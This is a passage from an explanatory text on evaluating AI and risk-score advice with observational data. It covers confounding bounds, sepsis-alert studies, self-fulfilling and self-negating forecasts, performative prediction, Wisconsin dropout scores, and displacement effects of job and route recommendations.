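The result depends on the limit Γ, which nobody can determine from the data. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, most variables changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2 at most, although age had a larger effect. An analyst who thinks any missing factor is no more important than most of the recorded ones could therefore use a Γ of about 1.2.

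They also used the bounds to choose who should get hormones, learning policies from the observational records and testing them on the trial data. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial benefit from treatment, whose size they varied. When the benefit was moderate, methods that ignored hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody. The cautious method avoided this harm and improved on treating nobody for some values of Γ. When treatment helped almost everyone, the cautious method did worse because it treated too few women.

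### Hidden confounding over many decisions

Small biases build up when a hidden factor affects one decision after another. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which treatment has no effect and a hidden coin toss decides who recovers, so the true recovery rate is always 50%. With Γ at 2, doctors choose the drug 59% of the time for patients who will recover and 41% of the time for the others. Among patients who get the drug at every decision, the odds of recovery are Γ^(T/2), where T is the number of decisions. An evaluator with unlimited data would therefore estimate that, if every patient always got the drug, 59% would recover after one decision, 67% after two and 97% after ten.

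Bounds that allow for hidden confounding at every step quickly become too wide to use. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the bounds in Namkoong and colleagues' examples stop being informative at a Γ of about 1.5. Namkoong and colleagues therefore also consider hidden confounding in only one decision. For example, a sepsis patient's undiagnosed heart failure might delay the first antibiotics, while later treatment follows protocols based on recorded measurements. In their simulation, the conclusion that early antibiotics were better held up to a Γ of 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a cruder bound. This approach requires knowing which decision was affected and assuming that the recorded data explain all the others.

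Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow hidden factors to affect an unlimited number of decisions, as long as earlier treatments do not influence those factors. A patient's income might meet this requirement, but an unrecorded complication caused by an earlier drug would not. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) found that even the tightest bounds widened as the number of decisions grew. The stroke registry has only two decisions, but the gain Rhee first found was so small that modest hidden confounding could explain it.

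### Fast and slow responses to a sepsis alert

Some studies of AI advice compare patients by how staff responded to it. Roy Adams and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University evaluated TREWS, a program that warns staff of possible sepsis, in five hospitals over two years. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) reports that the in-hospital death rate, adjusted for symptoms and severity, was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer.

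This can be interpreted as an effect of the fast response only if, among patients with similar records, response speed was unrelated to anything else that affected survival. But a quick confirmation may reflect a well-staffed ward or an attentive nurse, and both could help the patient in other ways. Confounding by indication could work in the opposite direction, since staff may respond fastest to patients who look desperately ill in ways that aren't recorded. If deaths fell from, say, 18% to 14.7%, the risk ratio would be 1.22 and the E-value about 1.75, so a moderately strong hidden factor could explain the difference.

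The timing of responses can also bias the comparison. Unless the researchers excluded early deaths, a patient who died an hour after the alert, before anyone had confirmed it, would count in the slow-response group. The fast group would then look healthier partly because its members had to survive until someone responded.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the comparison measures the effect of responding quickly to an alert, not the effect of having TREWS. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, and some clinicians would have recognised the sepsis just as quickly without one. Measuring the effect of TREWS requires a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians did not have it.

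### An emulated trial of AI use and depression

In target trial emulation, researchers design the randomised trial they would like to run, then imitate it with observational data. They specify who is eligible, which options they are comparing, when follow-up begins and what they will measure. This can prevent some timing mistakes, such as sorting people into groups by something that happens during follow-up, but people are still not randomly assigned to the options.

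Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, used three waves of an American survey to emulate a trial. They compared later depressive symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 27, between adults who used generative AI at least several times a week and those who used it less often. After weighting to make the groups comparable, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower, with an interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. If the assumptions hold, frequent use is therefore unlikely to cause a large average increase in symptoms.

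An earlier study, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression. It measured use and symptoms at the same time, so depression could have led people to use AI, or loneliness could have led to both. Treating the odds ratio of 1.3 as a risk ratio gives an E-value of at most about 1.9, so loneliness could explain the link without being an extreme risk factor. Perlis and colleagues, quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*, think confounding may have produced such findings.

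The emulated trial's result still depends on the assumptions that the survey recorded everything important that affects both AI use and later depression, and that the people who returned for follow-up represent those who did not, after any adjustment for recorded differences. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants (16.3%) returned. If frequent users who became depressed were especially likely to drop out, the study would have missed the harm it was designed to detect.

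Many frequent users had presumably also started using AI before the first survey. If AI use had already worsened their mood by then, adjusting for their initial symptoms would remove that harm from the estimate. A trial that assigned AI use to people who had never tried it would include these early effects. Perlis and colleagues also caution that their average result does not rule out harm to vulnerable people.

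## Risk scores that change the outcomes they predict

Many medical programs predict what will happen to a patient and leave the treatment decision to the doctor. Evaluators usually judge such a forecast by whether it comes true, but a doctor who acts on it can make it come true or prevent it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a forecast can harm patients by influencing their treatment and still do well on a standard test of accuracy.

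### A forecast that makes itself true

In their main hypothetical example, a hospital that offers radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer decides to limit it to those it expects to live longest, because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these patients needed it most, because fast-growing tumours also respond better to it.

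Here is an invented example of how this affects the model's measured accuracy. Suppose the hospital used to treat everyone, and 80 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survived for six months, as did 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumours. Without treatment, only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours would have survived that long. The model correctly forecasts survival rates of 80% and 40%, and the hospital then stops treating anyone whose forecast is below 50%.

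| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the usual measure of discrimination, which is how well a model separates people who will have an outcome from people who won't. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. When the hospital treated everyone, 120 survivors and 80 deaths made 9,600 pairs. The survivor had the higher forecast in 80 × 60 = 4,800 pairs, and the forecasts tied in 80 × 20 + 40 × 60 = 4,000. The AUC was therefore (4,800 + 2,000)/9,600 = 0.71. After the change it is (6,400 + 1,600)/10,000 = 0.80. The AUC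 rises even though twenty more patients die, because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

Doctors use some forecasts to decide which patients to spare from treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile aggressive treatment. If the treatment is futile, withholding it does no harm. But doctors can't tell from a forecast of 40% survival among treated patients how many would survive without treatment.

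### What accuracy measures can detect

The proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the hospital now treats only patients who score above a cut-off. If a high score means a good outcome and treatment helps both groups, the AUC cannot fall after the hospital adopts the model. Patients may be better or worse off when it rises. The AUC rises because patients with poor forecasts lost treatment if doctors used to treat everyone, or because patients with good forecasts gained it if doctors used to treat no one.

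An evaluator who knows the earlier practice can therefore work out what a change in AUC means:

| A high score predicts | Doctors used to treat | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table seldom applies exactly. The team offers it only as a check on models that hospitals have already adopted without a proper test. The team's simulations avoided extreme treatment effects, yet some harmful models still gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

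A second common test is calibration. A model is calibrated if, among patients given a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. This test would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example, because only 20% of the patients with a 40% forecast survived after the change. However, a model that improves care will also lose its calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it only if each group of patients keeps its old treatment or gets a new one that makes no difference to survival.

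The direction of the error is more informative. If the model was calibrated on earlier patients, its forecast estimates what would have happened under the old practice, so survival below the forecast suggests harm and survival above it suggests benefit. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, a new drug or a change in the patients could also explain the difference. The calibration result may also fail for models with many features, because the new practice can help some patients who share a forecast and harm others.

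The team recommends models that predict the outcome under each option. In the example, such a model would forecast that patients with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it. That would give the hospital a reason to treat them. Building such a model requires data from large randomised trials, or records free of unmeasured confounding. The best way to test it is a cluster-randomised trial like the one at Penda Health.

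### Warnings that look false because they worked

The opposite error occurs when a correct warning leads someone to prevent the outcome. Suppose 100 patients leave hospital with a 40% risk of readmission within a month, and another 100 leave with a 10% risk. A model forecasts both risks correctly, and nurses visit everyone whose forecast is above 30%. The visits cut the first group's risk to 10%, so 30 patients avoid readmission. But now only 10 of the 100 patients the model flagged are readmitted, and its AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.50. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model was worthless and might withdraw it.

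Fybish and Susnjak (2025) review 84 works in *When Predictions Shape Reality* and use hospital readmission as their main example of a self-negating forecast. They contrast it with forecasts of death, which can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Traffic forecasts can also negate themselves when many drivers crowd onto a road forecast to be clear.

Retraining the model makes the problem worse. The new records show a 10% risk in both groups, so the retrained model stops issuing warnings, the nurses stop visiting and the first group's risk returns to 40%. The next retraining restores the warnings, and the cycle repeats. To break the cycle, the hospital needs to know what happens to patients with a warning when nobody visits them. It could find out by randomly deciding whether some of these patients get visits, if it considered that ethical.

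### A sepsis score that followed the doctors

Doctors' actions can also make a forecast look better than it is. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use, scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They took each patient's highest score up to a given point and moved that point earlier:

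| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so a flag before treatment began was about as informative as picking a patient at random. The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, and in 84.8% of sepsis cases at least one of these came before the patient met the formal criteria. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, told reporters that some of the data behind the score probably reflected doctors' suspicions. The score could therefore rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis, which Kamran and colleagues call label leakage.

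Early scores were also based on less data, which could explain part of the fall. High scores triggered alerts at this hospital, so some alerts may have led to treatment that prevented sepsis, which would make them look like false alarms. Epic told Becker's, a hospital trade publication, that other organisations had found the model improved patients' outcomes. Such evidence is more relevant than an AUC if the comparisons behind it are fair.

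A newer version of the model does better on the same test. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it on 198,494 hospital visits without showing clinicians the scores, so the scores could not affect treatment. Using the definition of sepsis the model was trained on, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. It did not fall when they used the first blood culture or antibiotic order as the cutoff, but this is limited reassurance because that definition already dates the start of sepsis from cultures or antibiotics. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the AUC before clinicians recognised sepsis ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 across four health systems. For correctly flagged patients, the typical warning came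 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, so the newer version could help, but these results do not show that it does.

### From self-fulfilling prophecies to performative prediction

Social scientists studied this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because people would react to any forecast published with authority. The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, using the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is failing.

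In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when it changes the outcome. Simon considered an election. Suppose some supporters stay at home when a poll shows their candidate far ahead, so that a published forecast of p leads to a vote share of 66% − 0.2p. A forecast of 60% produces 54% and is wrong, but a forecast of 55% produces exactly 55%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the general argument in their survey, *Performative Prediction*. A forecast of 0% cannot be above the result, and a forecast of 100% cannot be below it, so if the result changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must equal its result.

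The nurse visits show why continuity matters, because no forecast for the high-risk patients can be right. Any forecast above 30% leads to a visit and a 10% risk, while any forecast of 30% or less leads to no visit and a 40% risk.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of cases, including their outcomes, that results from using it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on case z, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The performative risk is the model's average error on the cases that it helps to create:

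PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

PR(θ) ≤ PR(θ′) for every alternative θ′

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the cases that the current model creates:

average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ) ≤ average of ℓ(z; θ′) over D(θ), for every alternative θ′

Testing a model for optimality means scoring each alternative on the cases that alternative would create, while testing for stability means scoring every alternative on the current model's cases, which are the only ones a company or hospital has in its records.

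An example from the paper, with invented numbers, shows how the stable and optimal models can differ. In half of all cases, the model forecasts an event with probability 0.5 + θ, and the event happens with probability 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ, where 0.2θ is the influence of the forecast. The other half are a mirror image. The stable model has θ = 0.25, so it forecasts 75% and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It forecasts 83% although the event happens only 77% of the time, yet its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188. The exaggerated forecast lowers the error because it moves the event's probability closer to 0 or 1, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

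"Optimal" here means only that the forecasts have the smallest error. The event might be recovery or death, and the formula is the same for both unless the loss also includes what happens to people. An adviser rewarded for accuracy would therefore have an incentive to make its forecasts come true.

### Why retraining can settle on a bad forecast

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models on recent records. In the example above, a model trained before anyone acted on its forecasts has θ = 0.2. Retraining raises θ to 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable value of 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round multiplies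 the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. When ε is small and the loss is well behaved, the stable model is also close to the optimal one.

A hospital that treats patients according to a cut-off does not meet this condition, because moving a forecast from 31% to 29% can change the treatment of a whole group. Suppose the hospital in the radiotherapy example had set its cut-off at 30% instead of 50%. If a model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, doctors treat them and 40% survive. Suppose another model was trained on data from a year when a broken machine had left these patients untreated. It forecasts 20%, so doctors withhold treatment and 20% survive. Both models are calibrated and stable, so retraining would reproduce whichever one the hospital started with. The second model's records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so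 they cannot show that treatment would double survival. The same lack of overlap limits the evaluation of sepsis policies from old records.

Searching for the performative optimum would not help these patients, because their group's average squared error is lower without treatment. It is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 with treatment and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 without it, since deaths are more predictable when the patients go untreated. The model that leads to no treatment is therefore optimal by this measure.

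A stable model can also be as inaccurate as possible. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a model can pass every calibration test of a very broad kind and still have the highest performative risk of any model. For example, if an event always happens at the forecast rate, a forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but no better than tossing a coin, with an average squared error of 0.25. A forecast of 0% or 100% would also come true, with no error, but no one could learn this from records collected under the 50% forecast.

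The same paper extends the 1954 result by showing that, even when outcomes jump, an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that pass a chosen set of calibration tests. The algorithm must be able to choose some forecasts at random, and the forecasts must affect only outcomes, not the features used to make them. In the nurse example, the model could forecast just above 30% for a randomly chosen third of the high-risk patients and just below 30% for the rest. About 30% of the whole group would then return to hospital, which matches the average forecast, although each individual forecast would still be wrong.

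Recent surveys explain why bad stable models are hard to escape. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model. They also distinguish between reducing error by learning, which fits the model to people as they are, and by steering, which moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) states that neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general. Checking that a model is stable requires only data collected while it is in use, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing what would happen under every alternative model.

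*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework compares models only with each other, so it cannot define the effect of using a model rather than no model. That effect is often the one that matters most to a hospital or school system deciding whether to keep a risk score.

### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's public schools provide a large test of whether risk scores improve outcomes. Since 2012 the state has run the Dropout Early Warning System, which uses more than 40 features, such as test scores, family income and school size, to predict whether each pupil will finish high school on time. School staff can see its predictions online, and the state advises them to attend first to students with a high-risk label. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues,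 2023) examines nearly a decade of the system's records, including those of about 215,000 eighth-graders whose graduation outcomes were known.

The scores ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Almost 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. But a high-risk label is meant to prevent the outcome it predicts by getting the student help. Neither the accurate ranking nor the gap between the groups can show whether the labels did this, because students labelled high-risk were already more likely to drop out.

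The AUC was lower than the 0.86 in an earlier study of the system, and the scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating. Successfully helping high-risk students would have both effects, but probably not to this extent. If the label raised graduation by five percentage points, the AUC calculated from the three labels alone would fall by only about 0.02. The scores also understated graduation by more than such help would explain. Among White students with an 80% graduation rate, the typical score was about 0.35, compared with about 0.6 for other students with the same rate. A school that helped students strictly in order of predicted risk would therefore help White students before classmates who were equally likely to graduate.

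### Students just either side of the threshold

To estimate the effect of the label, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below a cut-off with people just above it. The system adds a margin of error, usually about 0.03, to each student's predicted probability of graduating, and labels the student high-risk if the total is below 0.785. With a margin of 0.03, a student with a predicted probability of 0.754 is labelled high-risk and one with 0.756 is labelled moderate-risk. Students this close to the cut-off are otherwise very similar, so a sudden difference in graduation rates between the two sides is evidence that the label had an effect.

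Very few students are exactly at the cut-off, so the researchers included everyone within 0.01 of it. Within that range, students with higher scores are still slightly more likely to graduate, and a simple comparison of averages would count this as an effect of the label. The researchers therefore fitted a separate straight line on each side:

graduation rate = a + τH + bd + cHd

Here d is the distance from the cut-off, and H is 1 for students labelled high-risk and 0 for the others. The terms with b and c let the two lines have different slopes. At the cut-off, d is zero, so the gap between the lines is τ, the effect of the label.

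| Change of label | Effect on graduation (percentage points) | 95% interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| From moderate to high risk | 4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| From low to moderate risk | 2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the label may have had no effect. Detecting a true effect of 4.8 points with 80% power would take about four times as many students near the cut-off. Widening the range around the cut-off would add enough students, but the straight lines would then be fitted to students who differ more from each other, which could bias the estimate.

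Unlike the adjustments in the stroke and depression studies, the design does not require data on everything that affects graduation. It assumes that students' other characteristics change smoothly across the cut-off. That assumption would fail if staff could move particular students' scores across the cut-off, or if the same cut-off triggered another programme. Manipulation seems unlikely here because the state calculates the scores with a complicated model.

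The estimate's main limitation is that it applies only to students near the cut-off. The state labels about 11% of students high-risk, and many have scores far below 0.755. A student with a score of 0.3 may need much more than a few meetings with a counsellor, or may benefit more from them than a student who was likely to graduate anyway. If all high-risk students gained 4.8 points, the state's graduation rate would rise by about half a point, or roughly 340 more graduates a year, but the comparison does not show that they would all gain that much.

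The estimate also measures the effect of receiving one label rather than another, not the effect of having the warning system at all. If counsellors helped students on both sides of the line, the gap would leave out the benefit they shared. If counsellors moved time from students just above the line to those just below it, the gap would overstate the total benefit. If staff used the scores instead of the labels, outcomes would not jump at the line even if the system helped students. To look for these broader effects, the researchers tested whether the scores helped predict graduation after accounting for all the features used to calculate them. That test also could not rule out that the system had no effect.

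Perdomo and colleagues also question whether individual scores are needed. Among the 11% of students ranked most at risk by a model that used only information about schools and districts, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for a model that also used individual records. If help raises the chance of graduating by the same amount for everyone who is not already almost certain to graduate, helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates. The radiotherapy example shows how this assumption can fail, since the people at highest risk may also benefit most.

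Randomised trials of similar systems are not limited to students near a cut-off. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial in 73 schools in three Midwestern states, with about 38,000 students, and gave roughly half the schools an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer students were chronically absent in those schools than in the others, but the system had no measurable effect on suspensions or low grades. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, reached similar conclusions. Both trials compared having a system with not having one. They ended too early to show whether more students graduated.

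## Job and route recommendations followed by many people at once

Advice can change outcomes for people who never receive it. If a chatbot helps one applicant get a job, another applicant may miss out. If an app sends one driver down a side road, the main road becomes slightly faster for everyone else. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one person's outcome depends on the advice other people received. Because interference also changes outcomes in the comparison group, an ordinary randomised trial can exaggerate the benefit of the advice or miss it.

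### A gain taken from other applicants

In a hypothetical town with 100 vacancies and 200 equally qualified job seekers, half of the job seekers find work without advice. If an AI model advises 100 of them, chosen at random, and employers hire 60 of these and 40 of the others, the hiring rate is 20 percentage points higher in the advised group. Employers still fill the same 100 vacancies, however. The advised group's rate rose by 10 points and the other group's fell by 10, so treating the full difference as a benefit of the advice counts the second group's loss as a gain.

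With interference, a person's potential outcomes depend on the share of people advised as well as on that person's own advice. Write Y(1, s) for the average outcome of people with advice when a share s of the market gets it, and Y(0, s) for the average outcome of people without it. Three different effects then need separate names:

effect shown by an ordinary trial = Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)

spillover on people without advice = Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)

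effect of advising everyone = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

In the town, these are 20 points, −10 points and zero. Economists call the effect of advising everyone an equilibrium effect, because it includes how the whole market adjusts.

The hiring rates in the example would arise if advice made a person's applications 1.5 times as effective while the number of vacancies stayed fixed. Under that assumption, the results at other shares would be:

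| Share advised | Advised people hired | Others hired | Gap in a trial | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 100 |
| 25% | 67% | 44% | 22 points | 100 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100 |
| 75% | 55% | 36% | 18 points | 100 |
| Everyone | 50% | – | – | 100 |

The first person to get the advice gains 25 points. As more people get it, that gain shrinks to zero, but the gap measured in the trial hardly changes.

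### A gain that the comparison hides

Roads can produce the opposite error. Suppose a highway takes 10 + n/50 minutes when n drivers use it, while a side road always takes 25 minutes. None of the 1,000 drivers knows about the side road, so they all use the highway, which takes 30 minutes. An app then tells 250 randomly chosen drivers to switch, and they do. The highway now takes 10 + 750/50 = 25 minutes, the same as the side road. The trial therefore shows no difference between the two groups, although everyone saves five minutes.

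Better advice would look even worse. With n drivers on the highway, the total travel time is

n(10 + n/50) + 25(1,000 − n) = n²/50 − 15n + 25,000

which is lowest when n is 375. The highway then takes 17.5 minutes, and the average trip falls to about 22 minutes. The 625 drivers whom the app sent to the side road take 7.5 minutes longer than the rest, so a trial would show that the advice harms the people who follow it. In fact, all of them arrive five minutes sooner than they used to.

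*Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) uses two standard benchmarks. In a Wardrop equilibrium, every driver takes the fastest route available, which in this example puts 750 drivers on the highway. The social optimum is the split with the lowest total travel time, which puts 375 there. The optimum is hard to maintain because drivers sent to the side road could save time by ignoring the app and taking the highway. A side-road driver who judged the app by comparing her trip with a highway driver's would have good reason to stop using it.

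The app helped in this example only because drivers did not know about the side road. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) explains that, in the standard theory of traffic where each driver has a negligible effect, recommendations that nobody wants to disobey cannot move traffic away from the ordinary equilibrium. The paper argues that this does not describe real roads, where Google Maps and Waze clearly influence drivers.

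*Mode Recommendation and Dynamic Routing Guidance for Improved Trip Quality* (2026) simulated a system that suggested how to travel as well as which route to take. The system cut average travel time by 8.7% compared with route guidance alone. Even travellers whose own advice stayed the same had better trips, because other people had moved out of their way. A trial that used those travellers as its comparison group would have missed part of the benefit. Similarly, officers at Penda without AI Consult may have learned from colleagues who had it, and treating some children for worms can protect their classmates.

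### Counselling for unemployed French graduates

In 2007 the French government began paying private agencies to help young graduates who had been out of work for about six months or more. Each participant got a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them weekly and look for suitable vacancies. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the program created jobs or only moved them from one person to another. The same question arises for an AI model that helps people apply for jobs.

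The researchers sorted 235 local employment areas into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly chose which area would offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its eligible job seekers, and then randomly chose who would get an offer. Researchers call this a saturation design because it varies the share of each market that gets the treatment. The two comparison groups are people without an offer in areas that had the programme and people in areas that did not have it.

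The main analysis covers 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start. Eight months later, the differences in the share with a stable job, meaning a permanent contract or one longer than six months, were as follows:

| Comparison | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| People with an offer, compared with others in programme areas | 2.5 |
| People without an offer in programme areas, compared with areas without the programme | −2.1 |
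| People with an offer, compared with areas without the programme | 0.4 |

An ordinary trial would have shown only the 2.5-point gap. Most of that gap came from losses among people who got no offer, and the remaining 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

Only 43% of the people in this analysis who were offered the programme took part, so the effect on participants was larger than the average effect on everyone offered it. Crépon and colleagues estimate that 36 of every 1,000 participants found a stable job because of the programme. But the same areas had about 2,300 eligible non-participants for every 1,000 participants, and a loss of 2.1 percentage points among them amounts to 48 jobs. The team warns against taking the resulting net loss of 12 jobs seriously, since the uncertainty easily includes zero. An evaluator who ignored displacement would have credited the programme with 57 jobs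 per 1,000 participants, or nearly ten for every €100,000 of extra spending.

Displacement depends on how many vacancies employers open. In standard models of job search, employers open more when good applicants become easier to find, so nobody loses out. Crépon and colleagues instead assume that each extra worker adds less output than the last, which limits how many vacancies employers open. Their model predicts more displacement when jobs are scarce, and the data fit. In areas with high unemployment at the start of the 2008 recession, eligible people who did not take part in the programme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas without it. The team found no clear displacement in other areas.

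The evidence for displacement across the whole sample is weaker. The loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level, and it appeared among men but not women, which the researchers did not expect and could not fully explain. The loss also did not clearly grow with the share of eligible graduates offered the programme, but this is a weak test because they made up only 19% of the young people looking for the same kinds of work. Raising the share of them with an offer from 25% to 75% therefore raised the share among all young competitors by only 9.5 points, and many declined the offer. The surveys also left out ineligible workers, who may have lost jobs to participants too.

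After 12 months, the difference between people with and without an offer had disappeared. The programme seems to have helped some graduates find work a few months earlier while others waited longer. An evaluator who looked only at the later surveys would have missed both the gains and the losses.

### Similar people, similar advice

Job advice can also hurt the people who follow it if it sends them all to the same place. Suppose 100 people apply for work at ten firms, one with five openings and nine with one each. If they spread out evenly, each firm gets ten applicants, and the firms hire 14 people in total. If one person then follows an AI model's advice to switch to the firm with five openings, that person has a 5 in 11 chance of being hired, or 45%, compared with an average of 14%. A model that considers one user at a time could find this advice sensible for each of them, but if everyone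 follows it, each person's chance falls to 5% and nine jobs stay empty.

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports a Danish experiment that found signs of this crowding. The researchers tested automated advice on about 92,000 people receiving unemployment benefits. The advice appeared on a website that benefit recipients had to visit every week, and consisted of the number of vacancies in the occupations they had listed, suggestions for other occupations, or both. An algorithm drew the suggestions from records of the jobs that earlier job seekers had moved into. The researchers gave the advice to nobody in ten municipalities, to 60% of job seekers in 44 others and to 90% in the remaining 44.

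In a simple comparison of people with and without advice, vacancy information raised earnings by 1.9% over a year, and neither the suggestions nor the two combined had a clear effect. But where fewer than half of local job seekers got advice, those who saw either vacancy information or suggestions worked and earned about 8.5% to 9.5% more. Where more than three-quarters got it, the gain was close to zero.

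Other job seekers who received advice lost out. Those with similar profiles saw similar information, and in areas where most people were advised, they applied for occupations where they competed more with each other. Unlike in France, people without advice did not lose out and may have gained slightly.

The evidence for the large gain at low shares comes from few places. The researchers measured each person's exposure across their own municipality and its neighbours, so only people in or next to one of the ten municipalities without advice could have a share below half. As a check, they looked at people who had been unemployed a year before the experiment and found no clear link between their earnings and the local share later advised. A 9% gain in earnings is still surprising, because the suggestions barely changed what people did. Across all areas, the suggestions raised the share of applications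 going to suggested occupations only from 26.5% to about 27.1%.

### Spreading recommendations across employers

A recommender can try to avoid crowding by sending similar people to different places. La Bonne Boîte, a website run by France's public employment service, uses past hiring records to predict which employers are likely to recruit, even if they have not advertised a vacancy. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in late 2019 in which researchers emailed links to particular employers to 533,557 job seekers and kept 266,740 others as a comparison group. Their model set the probability of recommending each employer to each person to maximise total expected hiring. It favoured employers with many predicted hires and jobs close to the person's own occupation, and assumed that each extra application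 to the same employer would lead to fewer extra hires than the one before.

Over the next four months, about 15.4% of the comparison group found short-term work. The emails raised this by 0.14 percentage points (p = 0.09) and had no clear effect on job finding overall. One reason is that few people acted on them. Recipients contacted about 7% of the employers recommended to them, and Behaghel and colleagues estimate they would have contacted about 6% anyway. The recommendations were well targeted. About one in 143 applications to recommended employers led to a job, compared with an estimated one in 386 if people had applied across the site's employers without targeting.

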